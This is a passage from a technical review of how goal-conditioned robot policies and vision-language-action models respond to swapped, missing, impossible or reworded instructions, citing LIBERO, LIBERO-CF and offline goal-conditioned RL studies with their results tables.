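| Checkpoint | Success with the original instruction | Completes some task with no instruction | Most frequent task with no instruction |
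|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | Bowl on the plate |
| GR00T N1.7, retrained | 92.5% | 63.0% | Wine bottle on the rack |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | Bowl on the plate |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's | 96.0% | 43.5% | Bowl on top of the cabinet |
| Fast-WAM, which also predicts future video | 95.5% | 30.5% | Bowl on the plate |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | Turn on the stove |

The default task differs between checkpoints that start from identical scenes, so it must come from the model and its training. The mix of demonstrations may explain the default for π0.5 and Evo-1, which both learned from all four LIBERO suites. Every task in LIBERO-Spatial is to put a bowl on the plate. The default is only a tendency. In the GR00T runs, the same start gave the same outcome under different random noise only 47–65% of the time.

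Impossible instructions didn't stop the robot either. The two GR00T checkpoints received sentences such as "eat the cream cheese" and "throw the bowl at the wall", which name objects in the kitchen but ask for something the robot can't do. Neither checkpoint stayed still in any of the 400 runs. NVIDIA's checkpoint completed one of the ten trained tasks in 73.0% of runs, and the retrained checkpoint did so in 61.0%. When the sentence named a missing object, as in "open the refrigerator door", the retrained checkpoint completed some task in 63.5% of runs.

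For these checkpoints, the instruction determined which task the robot did but not whether it acted. This is probably because no training example shows the robot waiting, so the policy never learns that some goals call for no movement. Every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still.

Jang and colleagues tried to add this ability in two simple ways. When they opened each instruction with the words "if no task is given do not move", none of the six checkpoints stayed still, and three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before. Fine-tuning GR00T to hold still whenever the instruction was blank, irrelevant or random letters worked better. The three resulting checkpoints completed no task in 1,800 runs with an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", but they still completed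 a task in 66–70% of runs when the instruction named a missing object. They had learned to recognize non-instructions but not to check whether the robot could carry out an instruction.

An agent that does its usual task after receiving an impossible goal may still follow its goal input when the goal is possible. These same two checkpoints did what the instruction said in 92% and 96% of runs when the request was possible. An impossible goal tests whether the agent can refuse, which is a separate ability from choosing between goals.

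An empty instruction may not reach the policy. In the widely used LeRobot software, the GR00T policy by default replaces it with "Perform the task."

SmolVLA's 2.5% is hard to interpret. The policy may select no task when it has no instruction. But the gripper touched the stove first in 198 of the 200 runs, and all five completed runs turned the stove on, so SmolVLA may have a default task that it seldom finishes. It also had the lowest success of the six on ordinary instructions. Alternatively, unfamiliar text may disrupt its movements, whatever the task. When Jang and colleagues put their "do not move" sentence in front of the correct instruction, SmolVLA's success fell from 75.5% to 1.0%, and in the tests by Ide and colleagues two irrelevant adverbs had a similar effect.

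When told to "do something", SmolVLA touched nothing in 153 of 200 runs, but its arm moved in all of them, typically by about 40 centimetres. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that it waits for an instruction either. Its high redirection rate is much clearer evidence that it can use an instruction in the form it learned.

### Reversing the direction in a maze

Goal inputs without language can steer an agent too. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots that receive the goal as a direction and a distance. In a maze, the straight line to the goal often runs through a wall, so they compute both quantities in a learned space. An encoder ψ, which learns from the agent's own movements, turns each position into a list of 64 numbers. If q(s) is the agent's current position and g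 the goal, the policy receives

v = ψ(g) − ψ(q(s)), r = ‖v‖, d = v / r

where d is the direction and r the distance. The policy also observes its full physical state, including its speed and heading. Training relabels the goals, so the policy learns to pursue many of them in the same maze.

Swaminathan and colleagues tested whether a trained policy uses d by changing only that input. The robot could push forward and turn but not slide sideways, and it had to get around a U-shaped maze. They ran three trained policies on 42 pairs of start and goal with four initial headings each, for 504 cases in total. The robots reached the goal in 45.8% of cases with the correct direction and in 0.2%, or about one case, with the direction reversed. In a second task, pushing a puck to a target, reversing the direction cut the success rate from 35.9% to 2.9%.

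The maze policies lost over 99% of their success, as measured by the reliance share. A policy that ignored d would have scored 45.8% both times, so the input clearly affects what the robot does. But Swaminathan and colleagues measured success only on the original goal, so we know that the robots stopped reaching it, not whether they went where the new input pointed.

Losing the original goal is weaker evidence than gaining the named one, because anything that disrupts the agent can cause the loss, as the irrelevant adverbs did with SmolVLA. Disruption can't explain a high redirection rate. If the tester names each of ten tasks equally often from similar starts and counts the first task completed, a policy that ignores the goal will on average complete the named task in at most 10% of runs, because its chances of completing each task first add up to at most 100%. The same limit applies to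 a policy that breaks down in the same way regardless of the new goal. The GR00T checkpoints reached 92% and 96%, which requires information about which task the instruction names.

The reversal is also a cruder change than a swap in LIBERO-Goal, because the opposite of a learned direction may not correspond to any place in the maze. Swaminathan and colleagues also supplied the direction to a wrong goal, which is closer to a valid swap. Success again fell substantially, but the distance input still described the original goal. Changing both inputs and counting arrivals at the second goal would give a redirection rate comparable to those from LIBERO.

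Two other results make mere disruption a less likely explanation. In the puck task, the robot still touched the puck often after the reversal, so it hadn't stopped functioning. In a simpler maze, Swaminathan and colleagues replaced the goal with the midpoint of the shortest route to it, without moving the agent. The policy's action kept roughly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.789 to the action for the final goal, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. When the replacement was an equally distant point off the route, the similarity was −0.072. The actions therefore depended on where the target was, as expected of an agent that heads for its goal.

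### A menu of trained goals

A high redirection rate shows that an operator can choose among the behaviours an agent has learned for a scene. In LIBERO-Goal there are ten such behaviours, and a policy that had memorised which one goes with each goal would pass every swap.

The suite makes this easy because the ten tasks start from similar layouts. Jang and colleagues found no significant difference between their starting states in where the objects and fixtures are, so a behaviour learned for the wine bottle works equally well from the drawer task's starting states. Success with paraphrases doesn't rule out a lookup table either, since a reworded instruction usually resembles its original more than it resembles the other nine instructions.

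The reactions to missing objects fit this picture. Each sentence naming a missing object led to much the same pattern of outcomes in the retrained GR00T checkpoint and the three checkpoints trained to hold still, as though the sentence selected the closest trained task. The four checkpoints share a base model and demonstrations, so the similarity could also come from shared misreadings. Some policies do repeat trained movements in tests that move or replace the objects, which is stronger evidence.

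If there is a table, its entries are probably more than fixed recordings of movements. When Xie and Alanwar degraded the camera images but left the instruction intact, OpenVLA-OFT's redirection rate fell from 97% to 11%. A policy that replayed a recording would not need the images after choosing a task. However, badly degraded images are unfamiliar input, which might disrupt even a policy that normally makes little use of images.

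How much this limit matters depends on the kind of goal. An agent that receives a one-hot code has a fixed set of goals by design, and being able to choose among them may be all its operator needs. The maze robots can receive any free position as a goal, so they are unlikely to store a separate behaviour for each one, although they too were tested only in mazes like those they had trained in.

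## Swaps to a familiar goal in a scene where it was never trained

The swaps in LIBERO-Goal use only goals the robot has practised in the same kitchen. LIBERO-Object allows a harder swap. Each table holds six grocery items and a basket, but in every demonstration at a given table, the same item goes in the basket. The robot learns to fetch the ketchup at one table and the milk at another, although there is milk on the ketchup table too. Asking for that milk gives the policy a recombined pair, with a familiar goal in a scene where it was never trained.

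Most policies fail this kind of swap, usually by fetching the ketchup instead of doing the named task. π0.5 completed the named task in 86–97% of swapped runs in LIBERO-Goal, but in only about one in nine in LIBERO-Object.

### Asking for another item on the same table

The LIBERO-Object figure comes from Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They kept each table and the robot's starting position fixed and changed only the item named in the instruction, testing each of the five other items on the table. Every named item was visible and within reach, and each is the usual target at one of the other tables. The basket and the type of movement stayed the same, so the swap changed only which item the robot should pick.

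The researchers tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future video as well as movements. Fast-WAM skips the video prediction when it controls the robot, while LingBot-VA keeps it. The researchers also ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on real robots, with six layouts of the same six objects. For each run, they recorded target selection (a committed approach to an object or an attempt to handle it) separately from completion.

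| Policy | Goes for the named item | Completes the named task | Goes for the usual item | Completes the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Fast-WAM, simulated | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
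| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The robots seldom headed for the named item, so clumsy grasping can't explain these results. A robot that picked one of the six items at random would head for the named one in 17% of runs, more often than any of these policies did. The real robots behaved much like the simulated ones, so the preference for the usual item isn't an artefact of the simulator.

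The new name did have some effect on π0.5. Jiang and colleagues also tried replacing every object name in the instruction with a random noun, such as "volcano" or "umbrella", and π0.5 still completed the usual task in 96.6% of runs, compared with 98.2% under the original instruction. When the instruction named another item on the table, that rate fell to 69.5%. So a name affected π0.5 much more when it matched something in view. But the robot fetched the named item in only 11.5% of runs, and in another 17% it went for the usual item and failed to finish. The instruction seems to have disrupted the robot's movement more often than it sent the robot to the named item.

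The other three policies showed no such difference. Their success rates on the usual task differed by at most four percentage points between instructions that named another item on the table and instructions that contained random nouns.

### The LIBERO-CF benchmark

Fang and colleagues built a whole benchmark of such swaps, called LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"). It takes LIBERO's scenes and gives each a new instruction that the robot could carry out there. There are 50 runs per task, in four suites:

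- CF-Spatial has 15 tasks, whose targets were only background objects in the original task. The policy has seen these objects many times but may never have learned to pick them up.
- CF-Object has 10 tasks that ask for a different object from the usual one.
- CF-Long has 10 multi-step tasks with new targets.
- CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects absent from fine-tuning (OOD stands for "out of distribution"). These are new goals, not recombined pairs.

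The benchmark counts how often the robot completes the named task and how often it completes the scene's original task instead. In each cell below, the first figure is for the named task and the second for the original one.

| Policy | CF-Spatial | CF-Object | CF-Long | CF-OOD (unfamiliar objects) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.1% / 80.7% | 0.0% / 97.6% | 0.2% / 54.4% | 0.1% / 81.7% | 0.4% / 78.6% |
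| π0 | 34.4% / 19.1% | 0.0% / 45.0% | 1.1% / 63.1% | 2.7% / 52.9% | 9.6% / 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 24.4% / 56.9% | 5.8% / 66.8% | 15.8% / 50.4% | 6.9% / 69.6% | 13.2% / 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 3.2% / 58.9% | 0.0% / 50.2% | 47.6% / 9.1% | 4.4% / 38.8% | 13.8% / 39.3% |

On average, all four policies completed the old task far more often than the named one. The unfamiliar objects don't account for this, because the gap remains when CF-OOD is excluded. Excluding it, π0.5 averages 15.3% on the named task and 58.0% on the old one, and OpenVLA-OFT averages 0.4% and 77.6%. The CF-Object results for π0.5 are close to those of Jiang and colleagues, who used the same kind of scene.

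In two cells, however, the policy completed the named task more often than the old one. π0 did so in CF-Spatial, and X-VLA did so by a wide margin in CF-Long. The same X-VLA checkpoint never completed the named task in CF-Object. A policy can therefore follow a new instruction over its trained habit in one scene but not in another, and the benchmark doesn't show why.

Fang and colleagues also recorded whether the gripper touched the named object, even if the robot didn't finish the task. π0 touched it in 70.9% of CF-Spatial runs but completed the task in 34.4%. π0.5 touched it in 51.6% of CF-Long runs but completed the task in 15.8%. In many of these runs, the instruction probably led the arm to the right object, but the robot lacked the skill to finish. A score for completion alone would count them as failures, along with the runs in which the robot ignored the instruction.

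Contact is a lenient measure, though, because an arm can brush against one object on its way to another. In CF-Long, π0.5 touched the named object in 51.6% of runs and the original target in 58.4%. These add up to 110%, so it touched both in at least 10% of runs. OpenVLA-OFT's results in CF-Object are less ambiguous, since it touched the usual item in 99.6% of runs and the named one in 2.0%.

π0.5's grasp positions show more directly how the instruction and the scene compete. Fang and colleagues mapped them over 50 runs of pick-and-place tasks. The grasps clustered tightly around the usual object when the model received the original instruction, and most still fell there when it received none. With a new instruction, they were spread over both the usual object and the named one. Removing the usual object doubled the average completion rate in CF-Spatial, from 20.0% to 40.0%, so its presence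 causes part of the failure.

The policies that succeed most often without an instruction also return most often to the old task. On ordinary LIBERO tasks with the instruction removed, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 69.1% success, π0.5 51.7% and π0 18.5%. Their rates on the old task, in the last column of the table, were 78.6%, 60.9% and 45.0% respectively. This pattern is consistent with both tests measuring how strongly the scene alone triggers a task, but three policies are too few to establish it.

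### What ten runs can exclude

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test in different scenes. It used VLABench, a simulated benchmark whose basic set has ten tasks with 500 demonstrations each, and a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on all ten tasks. In one task, the instruction names a fruit to put on a plate. When the researchers replaced that name with the name of another fruit in the scene, such as "peach" for "pear", the arm still reached for the original fruit in all 10 runs.

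If the true redirection rate is r, the chance of seeing no redirection in ten runs is (1 − r)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when r is about 26%, so the result makes higher rates unlikely but is compatible with any lower rate. A policy that went for the named item in 13% of runs, as π0.5 did in LIBERO-Object, would show no redirection in about one in four tests of this size. The fruit test therefore can't show that π0.5 ignores the instruction more completely here than in LIBERO-Object, but it does rule out rates as high as those in LIBERO-Goal.

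It is also unclear which kind of swap this was, because VLABench varies its objects and instructions between scenes, and Bhardwaj and colleagues don't say whether the new combinations were absent from training. If the policy had practised fetching the peach in such scenes, its failure would be stronger evidence that it ignores the name.

In the opposite test, the instruction stayed the same and the target fruit swapped places with another object. The robot grasped the target at its new position in 3 of 18 runs and reached for the old position in the others. So in the first test, the robot may have reached for the pear because of its position, not because it was a pear.

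### How much of each suite's success needs the instruction

The wrong-instruction test by Li and colleagues scores only the original task, but it covers three policies on all four LIBERO suites. It gave each scene the instruction for the task five places later in its suite. Each cell in the table shows success on the original task under the wrong instruction, followed by the reliance share. The cells are based on 250 paired runs each, except those for LIBERO-Long and the one for π0.5 in LIBERO-Object, which are based on 100.

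| Policy | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.0% (share 100%) | 2.4% (97%) | 1.2% (99%) | 0.0% (100%) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.0% (100%) | 74.4% (23%) | 96.4% (2%) | 87.0% (8%) |
| π0.5 | 0.0% (100%) | 72.4% (27%) | 32.0% (67%) | 58.0% (39%) |

Only the Goal column consists entirely of trained pairs. Six of the ten Object swaps are recombined pairs, while the other four and all the Long swaps are infeasible.

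In Spatial, the necessary objects are always present, but the instruction may still not match the scene. "The black bowl on the stove" describes neither bowl if both are elsewhere, and Li and colleagues checked only whether the objects exist. If a policy picks up the usual bowl after such an instruction, that doesn't show it would ignore an instruction it could follow.

The row for π0.5 is the most informative, because a single checkpoint produced all four results. When given a wrong instruction, it never completes the original task in Goal but completes it 72.4% of the time in Spatial. Its dependence on the instruction therefore varies with the scene and with how many goals that scene had in training.

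The 67% share for π0.5 in Object doesn't agree with the other experiments. π0.5 completed the original task in 32.0% of runs here, but in 66.8% in CF-Object and 69.5% in the test by Jiang and colleagues, which would put its share at about 30%. The choice of swaps is a better explanation for the difference than chance variation between runs. The shares for single tasks ranged from 0% to 100%, so an average over ten swaps depends heavily on which ten they are, and four of these named a missing item. Chance variation is unlikely to explain the difference because the 95% interval around the 67% is 58% to 77%.

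OpenVLA's high shares don't show that it would have fetched the named item. It may break down when the instruction and scene don't match. This is plausible because it also succeeds much less often when someone rewords the correct instruction.

### Whether fine-tuning produces vision-action models

Fei and colleagues, who built LIBERO-Plus, concluded from runs with a blank instruction that fine-tuned VLAs "degenerate into vision-action models", as Li and colleagues quote them. Such models act on what they see and disregard language.

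In LIBERO-Object, the instruction has almost no effect on OpenVLA-OFT. Fang and colleagues found that the model succeeded in 98.4% of runs with an instruction and 98.2% without one, and a wrong instruction changes its behaviour almost as little. In LIBERO-Goal, the same model usually completes the task the instruction names. OpenVLA went through the same kind of fine-tuning but depends on the right instruction in every suite.

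A defensible version of the claim is that fine-tuning can produce a policy that ignores language in scenes where the demonstrations never required it.

LIBERO-Plus also includes an experiment that replaces the goal and scores the robot on the new task. Li and colleagues argue that this score measures how well a skill carries over to another object, since a policy could understand the new goal but be unable to achieve it. They avoid that problem by scoring only the old task. Fang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues score both tasks, so their results are better evidence of whether an operator can redirect the robot.

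Some evidence of the same tendency comes from outside LIBERO. RoboTwin 2.0 is a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks for a two-armed robot. Jiang and colleagues replaced its instructions with random sentences, such as a remark about a lamp next to a cake, and scored the policies on the original tasks. In the standard version of the benchmark, the four policies kept between 55% and 70% of their success, so much of what they do there must come from the scene alone. The drop in success could mean that the policies use the instruction, or only that unfamiliar text disrupts them.

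### A few demonstrations of the other goals

If the scene shortcut comes from training each scene with one goal, demonstrating other goals in the same scene should weaken it. Fang and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with π0.5. Each scene allowed three tasks. They fine-tuned the policy on 20 demonstrations of one task and at most two of each alternative, then ran it ten times per instruction. The table shows how many of those runs completed the alternative task.

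| Demonstrations of each alternative | Left cup | Right cup | Cup on plate | Cup in basket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 3/40 |
| 1 | 1/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 | 2/10 | 8/40 |
| 2 | 4/10 | 2/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 | 22/40 |

Two demonstrations against 20 were enough to raise the total from 3 to 22 of 40. Some of this gain may be skill, since a demonstration of placing a cup in a basket also teaches the movement. Skill is a weaker explanation for the left and right cups, because all three cups were identical and the robot could already pick up the middle one. With one demonstration of each alternative, π0.5 took the middle cup in 8 of 10 runs when asked for the left one and in 7 of 10 when asked for the right one. It lifted the middle cup in all 15 of those runs.

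The wording or the kind of difference matters too. In another scene, most of the demonstrations showed the robot picking up a can of Coke. After one demonstration for each of the other cans, π0.5 went for the Sprite in 10 of 10 runs and the Fanta in 9 of 10. The cans have the same shape, so all three are equally hard to grasp. Perhaps the model's earlier training on web images made brand names easier to connect with objects than "left" and "right", but the experiment doesn't test this.

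An agent can also show its old habit by doing more than the goal requires. In one scene, the robot had 20 demonstrations of putting an apple on a tray and then a banana. When instructed to place only the apple, it added the banana in 8 of 10 runs. A goal predicate that checks only whether the apple is on the tray would have scored all ten runs as successes. The same problem can arise when goals aren't given in language, for example if an agent passes through the goal position on its way to the usual one.

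Training can also strengthen the shortcut. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned another version of π0.5 with the instruction randomly removed from some examples. They ran it with a guidance method meant to strengthen the instruction's influence, but in CF-Spatial it still completed the named task in 3.7% of runs and the old one in 86.5%, compared with 24.4% and 56.9% for the ordinary checkpoint. Removing the instruction during training rewards a policy for inferring the task from the scene, which a swap then exposes.

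### What competent pursuit of the old goal shows

When a robot is asked for the milk but smoothly puts the ketchup in the basket, the scene determined what it did, and an operator could not have redirected it there by changing the goal. Its perception and control still worked despite the unfamiliar combination of scene and goal, and it did not choose the milk and then fumble the grasp.

This inference requires that the new goal reached the policy. In LIBERO-PRO, a delivery fault prevented this. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, random sentences lowered all four policies' success rates in LIBERO-Object by 13 to 50 percentage points, so changes to the text do reach these policies. Tests inside the networks support this.

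Completing the old task doesn't show that the policy could have completed the new one, even if it was trained on the new goal in another scene. The targets in LIBERO-Object hardly move, so the policy may have learned "fetch the milk" only as a movement to the milk's position in its own training scene. If so, fetching the ketchup instead would reflect both the policy's training in the ketchup scene and its lack of any learned way to reach the milk there.

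The item the robot picks up doesn't always show which habit it followed either. Suppose the milk stands in roughly the same place on its table as the ketchup does on the ketchup table. A policy that responds to "milk" by replaying its milk movement would then pick up the ketchup when tested at the ketchup table. This would be an instruction shortcut, but the tester would record it as a scene shortcut. To tell the two shortcuts apart, a tester needs scenes in which the milk and ketchup movements end at different objects.

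The conclusion is strongest for OpenVLA-OFT outside LIBERO-Goal and for GR00T N1.7, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA in LIBERO-Object, which almost never went for the named item. π0.5 shows the same preference less consistently. The conclusion doesn't extend to π0 with former background objects or to X-VLA in the multi-step scenes, where the policies often followed the instruction. None of these results mean that a policy can't use a goal, since several of the same models choose reliably among the ten goals of LIBERO-Goal.

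This pattern does not require language. A robot trained by imitation with one goal code per scene could also ignore the code without doing worse in training. Agents trained with relabelled goals should be less prone to ignoring the goal, but the risk may return if a designer then fine-tunes them on scenes that each have a single target.

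## Swaps to goals absent from training

A robot may fetch the ketchup when asked for the milk even though the word "milk" appeared in its training. If a goal was absent from training, the policy may fail because it cannot interpret that goal, even if it uses its goal input. The clearest example comes from an experiment that changed only the wording of the goal.

### The same goal in new words

Li and colleagues ran the older OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial from 250 starting states, once with each task's training instruction and once with a paraphrase. The paraphrases came from a language model prompted to keep every object, relation and goal the same. Paraphrasing lowered the success rate from 85.6% to 47.6%.

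The objects, starting states and required movements were the same in both runs, so lack of skill can't explain the drop in success. Ignoring the instruction can't explain it either, because a policy that did so would succeed equally often with any wording, and OpenVLA's success falls to 2.4% when it gets another task's instruction. OpenVLA depends on its instruction but often can't interpret a new version of it.

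The errors were largely systematic. When OpenVLA computed an action for each of three paraphrases and executed the one closest to the others, its success rose only to 53.2%, an increase that could be due to chance. Success dropped less for paraphrases that more closely resembled the training sentence, but a human's judgement of whether they meant the same thing did not predict the size of the drop.

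This suggests that OpenVLA matches sentences by their surface wording, though not very well. In LIBERO-Spatial, a simple program that picks the training instruction with the most similar letter sequences finds the right task for 75.7% of restructured sentences. If OpenVLA did the same and then performed the chosen task as well as usual, it would succeed in about 65% of runs. It succeeded in 37.6%, so either its matching is cruder or unfamiliar sentences also disrupt its movements.

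A policy can also withstand rewording because it ignores the words. Paraphrasing lowers OpenVLA-OFT's score by only 1.6 points in LIBERO-Object, where even a wrong instruction hardly affects it, but by 10.4 points in LIBERO-Goal, where it needs the instruction. The size of the loss also depends on which words change. Li and colleagues' paraphrases kept the object names. They cite a loss of about 33 points for the same model and suite on LIBERO-Para, a benchmark that also varies those names.

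### Retraining on paraphrases

Li and colleagues then trained OpenVLA further on its own LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations, keeping the movements the same but replacing the instructions with 210 paraphrases, 21 for each task. They gave a control policy the same additional training with the original instructions, to separate the effect of the new phrasings from that of more training.

The retrained policy succeeded in 83.6% of runs with paraphrases and 81.6% with the original instructions, a difference within the noise. The control still lost 32 points with paraphrases. A second pair of training runs gave similar results, with a loss of 2.0 points for the retrained policy and 36.8 for the control. The retrained policy's robustness did not come from ignoring language, since it succeeded in only 2.8% of runs under a wrong instruction and its reliance share was still 97%.

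The table shows how much each kind of rewording changed success, in percentage points, compared with the same policy's success on the original instructions.

| Change to the instruction | OpenVLA before retraining | After retraining on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | −14.8 | +0.8 |
| Mixed rephrasing | −38.0 | +2.0 |
| New sentence structure | −48.0 | −2.4 |
| Typing errors (absent from retraining) | −28.8 | −6.8 |
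| Conversational phrasing (absent from retraining) | −28.0 | +2.0 |

The last row shows that the policy also improved on phrasings it had never received, while the control lost 26.4 points on them. Retraining added no new movements, so OpenVLA must already have had the skills and lacked only the connection between them and the new sentences.

One of the researchers compared all 240 evaluated paraphrases with the originals, without knowing each paraphrase's type, and judged that 78 changed the task. Excluding these still leaves a loss of 35.7 points, so the changed tasks don't explain the loss.

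The retrained policy may have learned to treat sentences with different meanings as the same. Its success on the original task should have dropped if it had responded to the altered meanings, but it fell by only 1.9 points on the paraphrases judged to change the task, compared with 40.2 for the control. Li and colleagues can't tell whether the policy is too insensitive or the judgements were too strict. The wrong-instruction test rules out only extreme insensitivity. Requests written by people would be a better test, because language models both wrote and screened all these paraphrases.

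### What a new goal demands

Reworded training goals are the easiest new goals for a policy to follow, because it has already learned how to achieve them.

| What is new | Example | What the policy must do |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | "Settle the bowl onto the plate" instead of "place" | Recognise a goal it already knows |
| A value within the trained range | A target position between two trained ones | Blend learned movements |
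| A value outside the trained range | A target on the left after training only on the right | Extend a learned rule beyond its data |
| A combination of known parts | "Red cube" after "red cylinder" and "blue cube" | Interpret each part and combine them |
| An object or skill | "Pour the tea" for a robot that has only moved blocks | Draw on earlier training or find out by trying |

The kind of goal input limits which of these can arise. Coordinates, for example, can take new values but can't be reworded.

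Relabelling makes it harder to tell whether a goal is new. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that some methods use any state in the data as a goal. A position that no one requested may therefore still be a trained goal. Many methods are also not meant to reach goals outside the data. As Zhou and colleagues define the standard problem of learning from fixed data, the policy has to reach only goals that the dataset contains.

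### Target positions outside the trained range

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic test of unseen target positions in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* Their simulated robots learned from fixed datasets to reach positions or to push, lift or slide objects to them. Each dataset covered only part of the workspace. In one, the object always started and ended on the right side of the table. Nine test tasks stayed within the range of the data and 17 went outside it.

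Of the 17 tasks, four change only where the object starts, four change both the start and the goal, and nine change only the goal. The last column below averages the success rates that Yang and colleagues report for the nine goal-only tasks.

| Method | How it learns | Within range (9 tasks) | Outside range (17) | Only the goal is new (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Copies the recorded actions | 59.5% | 21.7% | 15.9% |
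| GCSL | Copies them after relabelling the goals | 62.3% | 28.8% | 23.7% |
| DDPG+HER | Estimates which actions lead to reward | 44.6% | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| CQL+HER | Does the same, but assumes unrecorded actions are poor | 68.7% | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| WGCSL | Relabels goals and copies better actions more often | 88.1% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| GOAT, best version | Extends WGCSL, with more weight on unusual examples | 91.2% | 70.9% | 68.3% |

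The weighted forms of copying in the last two rows did best on new goals. GOAT, which Yang and colleagues developed for such goals, reached 99.9% of targets on the untrained side of the table when it only had to move the gripper there. When it had to slide an object, it succeeded on 77.4% of near targets and 25.1% of far ones. A far target requires a harder push, so those failures may reflect a lack of skill rather than a misread goal.

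Reaching takes little more than moving to a point, yet behaviour cloning fell from 92.0% on the trained side to 30.4% on the other. It had probably learned movements that suited the trained positions rather than a general rule for using the coordinates.

In two of the tasks, Yang and colleagues also fixed the starting state and mapped success across the whole goal area, which amounts to a large set of goal swaps. CQL+HER succeeded mostly within the trained half, while GOAT succeeded over the largest area outside it. An agent can follow its goal input throughout one region and fail just outside it. A tester who tried only goals from the untrained half might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores its goal input.

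In a simpler problem, a point moves across a plane, and the best policy is to move by g − s, the difference between the goal and the current position, up to a maximum step size. This rule works for any goal, including those absent from training. Yang and colleagues trained policies mainly on goals along the upper half of a circle and tested them on the whole circle and on one twice as large. With clean demonstrations, behaviour cloning also reached goals in the lower half, but with noisy ones it copied the noise and failed. CQL+HER stayed in the upper half even after clean demonstrations, because it penalises actions missing from the recorded data, which discourages downward moves.

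They also derived an upper bound on how much worse a learned policy π does than an expert. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference in expected reward is at most

2R/(1 − γ)² · [imitation error + expert gap + d(T, S) + √((log 2|Π| + log 1/δ) / 2m)]

R is the largest possible reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and m is the number of training examples. The imitation error measures how poorly π copies its examples, and the expert gap measures how far those examples are from the best actions. The term d(T, S) measures how much the start–goal pairs in the test differ from those in training.

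The bound suggests improvements such as copying better actions and adding examples by relabelling, but it can't guarantee success on goals that lie entirely outside the data. For these goals, d(T, S) takes its maximum value of 2, so the bound is at least 4R/(1 − γ)². When rewards lie between 0 and R, no policy can fall short of the expert by more than R/(1 − γ), so the bound holds even for a useless policy.

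The experiments support the method better than the bound does. Yang and colleagues added the method's parts one at a time. Copying better actions more often raised success on the 17 tasks by 24.3 points. Giving extra weight to unusual examples, which they did to counter the difference between training and test, raised it by 4.5 points.

A more recent method, from *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), builds into the policy the assumption that if the scene and goal rotate together, the right action rotates with them. When trained on goals in one quadrant of the workspace, it did better across the whole workspace than the same method without this assumption. Both did worse than when they were trained on goals from the whole workspace. About a quarter of the test goals were in the trained quadrant, so the averages understate how hard the new goals were.

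*Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) extends imitation to unseen goals by relating them to demonstrated ones and learning how the action should change with the goal. It raised success on such goals in five simulated and two real tasks, and it indicates which unseen goals it is likely to handle. It works only with compact goals such as coordinates, not with images or sentences.

### New combinations of known conditions

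In 2021, Stooke and colleagues tested agents on unseen goals in XLand. Each test goal has up to three alternatives, and each alternative has up to three conditions, such as holding a yellow sphere. With about 200 conditions to choose from, more than 10¹⁸ goals are possible, so a tester can easily find one absent from training.

They also defined a distance between goals, which is the share of possible situations where one goal is satisfied and the other isn't. For example, the goals "hold the purple sphere" and "hold the purple sphere while seeing the opponent" involve two conditions, which can be true or false in four combinations. Only holding the sphere without seeing the opponent satisfies one goal but not the other, so the distance is 0.25. The distance measures how new a goal is, but not how much the agent's behaviour has to change, since keeping an opponent in sight can be much harder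 than picking up a sphere.

The test set contained 11,746 tasks, made from 1,678 pairs of world and game, each with seven choices of other players. Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including Capture the Flag, and kept them out of training. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a human could solve.

Earning some reward is weak evidence that the agents used their goal, because an easy goal can hold for a moment by chance. Their behaviour along the way is stronger evidence. Stooke and colleagues saw them try different things until the goal was satisfied. An agent can't observe its own reward, so it must compare the situation with its goal input to recognise success. An agent that works this way can achieve a new combination without having learned a separate movement for it.

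All these goals are new combinations of familiar relations between familiar objects and players. A few of the handwritten tasks come closer to requiring new skills, such as stopping a rolling sphere from reaching a floor without holding the sphere.

### RoboFollow

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, tested new combinations in language. They trained policies on 75 tasks with 50 demonstrations each, in scenes where the arrangement of objects rarely reveals the task. They measured this by scene entropy, the average uncertainty about the task once the scene is known:

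H(T | S) = −Σ p(s) Σ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

Here p(s) is the share of demonstrations in scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of those demonstrations that show task t. If 16 tasks are equally common in a scene, the entropy is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. RoboFollow's average is 3.78 bits and LIBERO-Goal's is 3.32 bits. LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object have 0 bits because Guo and colleagues count each task's layout in those two as a separate scene.

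The benchmark has four levels, which vary the instruction and the layout separately. The table gives π0.5's average results over the four groups of scenes. The intent score measures whether the robot went for the right thing, even if it failed to finish.

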